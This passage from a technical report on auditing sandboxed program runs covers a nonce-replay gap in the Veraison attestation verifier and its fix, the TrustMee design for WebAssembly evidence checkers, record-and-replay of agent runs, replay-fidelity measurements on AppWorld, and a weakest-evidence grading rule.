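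Veraison sent a new nonce for each session, and the TPM included it in the signed report. But these two schemes checked only the signature and the measurements, not the nonce. Veraison then repeated the session's nonce in its own result, so it appeared to have checked the report's nonce. Someone who had captured one good report could submit it again after the machine had changed, and Veraison would still approve it.

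Sokolov found the gap while replacing a small home-made checker with Veraison. The old checker had four verdicts, including "expired" for a report with the wrong nonce. Veraison approved good evidence and rejected both a changed outcome and a damaged signature, but it had no equivalent of "expired". Sokolov searched the scheme's code and found no mention of a nonce. The second TPM scheme had the same gap, while three schemes for other hardware did compare the nonce.

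The fix adds one line that makes the report's nonce available to Veraison's policy, and a short policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both changes, Veraison approved a report in its original session and rejected the identical report in a later one.

Sokolov told the Veraison developers about this on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds tests for replayed reports, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy rule, so operators presumably have to add the comparison themselves.

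The experiments used a TPM emulated in software, and Sokolov ran only one of the two faulty schemes. The emulation matters little here because the missing comparison was in Veraison's code. Anyone who runs a verifier can look for similar gaps by giving it evidence it should reject, including a genuine report from an earlier session.

### TrustMee

Each kind of TEE has its own evidence format, so verifiers need a separate module for each one. Trustee, another open-source verifier, comes with 11. These modules read data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in one of them could compromise how Trustee checks every kind of evidence.

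Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose that the evidence should supply or name its own checking program, compiled to WebAssembly. The verifier handles it like this:

1. It hashes the checking program and, if the program is signed, identifies the signer.
2. It runs the program in a WebAssembly sandbox with a limit on computation. An unsigned program, or one from an unknown signer, gets no network access.
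3. The program checks the evidence and returns what it found, such as the measurement.
4. The verifier compares these findings with its policy, which must also approve the checking program's hash or signer.
5. It signs the result.

Without the approval in step 4, a dishonest sender could supply a checking program that accepts everything. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise a malicious program could describe its evidence as coming from an Intel processor and have the verifier judge it by Intel's rules.

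The sandbox protects the verifier and its signing key from a faulty checking program, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that TrustMee can't detect an approved program that checks the evidence wrongly. Approving a program's signer instead of its exact hash makes updates easier, but an attacker may then be able to send an old version with a known flaw, so the signatures expire. An auditor with a very old record could approve the exact hash instead.

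TrustMee worked with evidence from AMD and Intel processors. With the checking program already loaded and the host handling some of the cryptography, TrustMee was about as fast as Trustee for two Intel formats and less than 3 milliseconds slower for AMD's. It can also check evidence about software. One checking program reads a confidential container's policy and lists the images and commands the policy permits, whereas Trustee reports only a hash. The list would help with the profile check, because an auditor could see what differs when a hash doesn't match.

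### Running the code again

The auditor can also run the captured program again and compare the results. The sales program needs only `sales.csv` and its image, but other programs depend on things that change between runs, so the controller has to record those too.

| Source of variation | What the controller records | What the rerun does |
|---|---|---|
| Time | the times the program read from the clock | gives it the same times |
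| Randomness | the seed, or the random values the program received | gives it the same values |
| Network | each request and its reply | returns the saved reply without contacting the service |
| Model replies | the full reply, with the prompt, model and settings | returns the saved reply without calling the model |

For an agent, *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds the policy, the agent's memory, the definitions of its tools and the versions of its software libraries.

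The controller has to save the model's reply because the settings alone won't reproduce it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. The order of rounding in its arithmetic can vary with how many requests the server handles together. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did repeat its replies exactly.

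Saved replies work only while the program makes the same requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a rerun needs a rule for requests that have no saved reply. *NovaFabric* stops the replay with an error at any divergence. This is the right choice for an auditor, because an invented or live reply would turn the rerun into a different run.

Recording a run can take little extra time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) added 23 microseconds for each recorded exchange between an agent and something unpredictable. Replaying six recorded failures gave identical results 20 times without calling a model, although the test used simulated model replies. *Chronicle* can also use saved replies for some steps and run new code for the rest, so a developer can test whether a fix would have prevented an incident.

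Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how often reruns match. They took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, and reran each agent's saved code without a model. In one set of reruns, they set the random seed once at the start. In another, they also reset the random generator before each agent step. They ran every case twice and counted it only if both reruns matched.

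| What had to match | Seed set once | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the first row were harmless. In 25 cases with the seed set once, the printed text differed only because login tokens had different expiry times. When Liu and Lu let these cases continue, 24 reached the same database state. An auditor who treated every difference in the text as tampering would have raised many false alarms.

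In four other cases, the printed output and test results matched, but the stored messages and password-reset codes in the database differed. Comparing only what a program prints would have missed this. One old version of AppWorld can't show how common such cases are elsewhere, but an auditor should compare the files a program changed as well as its declared output.

Not every rerun needs to match byte for byte. *MindForge* (2026), a system for training small models to write software, rebuilds each program in a fresh sandbox from a build script that an AI agent wrote. Its checks require the original and rebuilt programs to print the same text and end with the same exit code, but the program files may differ.

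If the auditor reruns the sales program and gets `4be1...` again, this supports the record by showing that the recorded program produces the recorded summary from the recorded input. The operator would have had trouble inventing that combination without running the program at some point.

Matching output doesn't show that the program is safe. A program could write the correct summary and also send the customers' names to a stranger whenever it finds a network connection, and its output would be the same with or without one. The match also doesn't show that the original run was in a microVM. If the auditor uses the captured image, a tampered library in it will produce the same wrong figures again. Building the image independently would help, as in the TanStack case. Since the program may be hostile, the rerun needs its own cell.

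*Safe to Resume?* describes another danger of resuming from an old checkpoint. The restored cell may hold approvals that no longer fit the current state of files and outside services, so the controller should check those approvals again before letting the cell continue.

### The weakest necessary evidence

After all this the auditor may have strong evidence on some points and almost none on others. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, give a rule for combining it. They grade each kind of evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and treat unclear evidence as Absent. The grade for a claim `D` is then:

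```
L(D) = min e(d), over every d that D needs
```

`e(d)` is the grade of one kind of evidence. `D` must include that kind if its failure alone would undermine the claim. The rule takes the lowest grade, not the average, so good evidence on one point can't make up for a gap on another.

For the sales run, with no hardware report, the grades might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Grade |
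|---|---|---|
| `summary.json` hasn't changed since the controller signed the record | a trusted key, a valid signature and a matching hash (all Strong) | Strong |
| The program had no network access | a signed, approved profile (Strong); proof that the limit took effect (Moderate, because only the controller reports it) | Moderate |
| No copy of `sales.csv` is left from the run | a signed destruction entry (Strong); proof that nobody copied the data (Weak) | Weak |
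| The program would be safe with network access | tests with network access (Absent) | Absent |

These grades are only illustrations, and another auditor might choose different ones, but they show where more work would help. A second signature on the record would leave the network claim at Moderate, while hardware evidence about the controller, combined with a test of the network block, might raise it.

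The auditor can also make a narrower claim. "The controller reported erasing the disk key" needs only the signed destruction entry as evidence, so it can be rated Strong even when "no copy is left" is rated Weak. Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that does well on simulated websites. The result can support a claim about tasks in that sandbox, but the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts is rated Absent if nobody has tested the limits on those accounts.

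The rule sets only an upper limit. A claim could still be false even if all its evidence is graded Strong, because the pieces may not be enough together, and the grades aren't probabilities. Someone also has to decide which evidence a claim needs. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient.

The rule also suggests where to look for forged evidence. An attacker gains nothing by making a Strong item look stronger, so the forgery has to target whatever would otherwise have limited the claim's strength.
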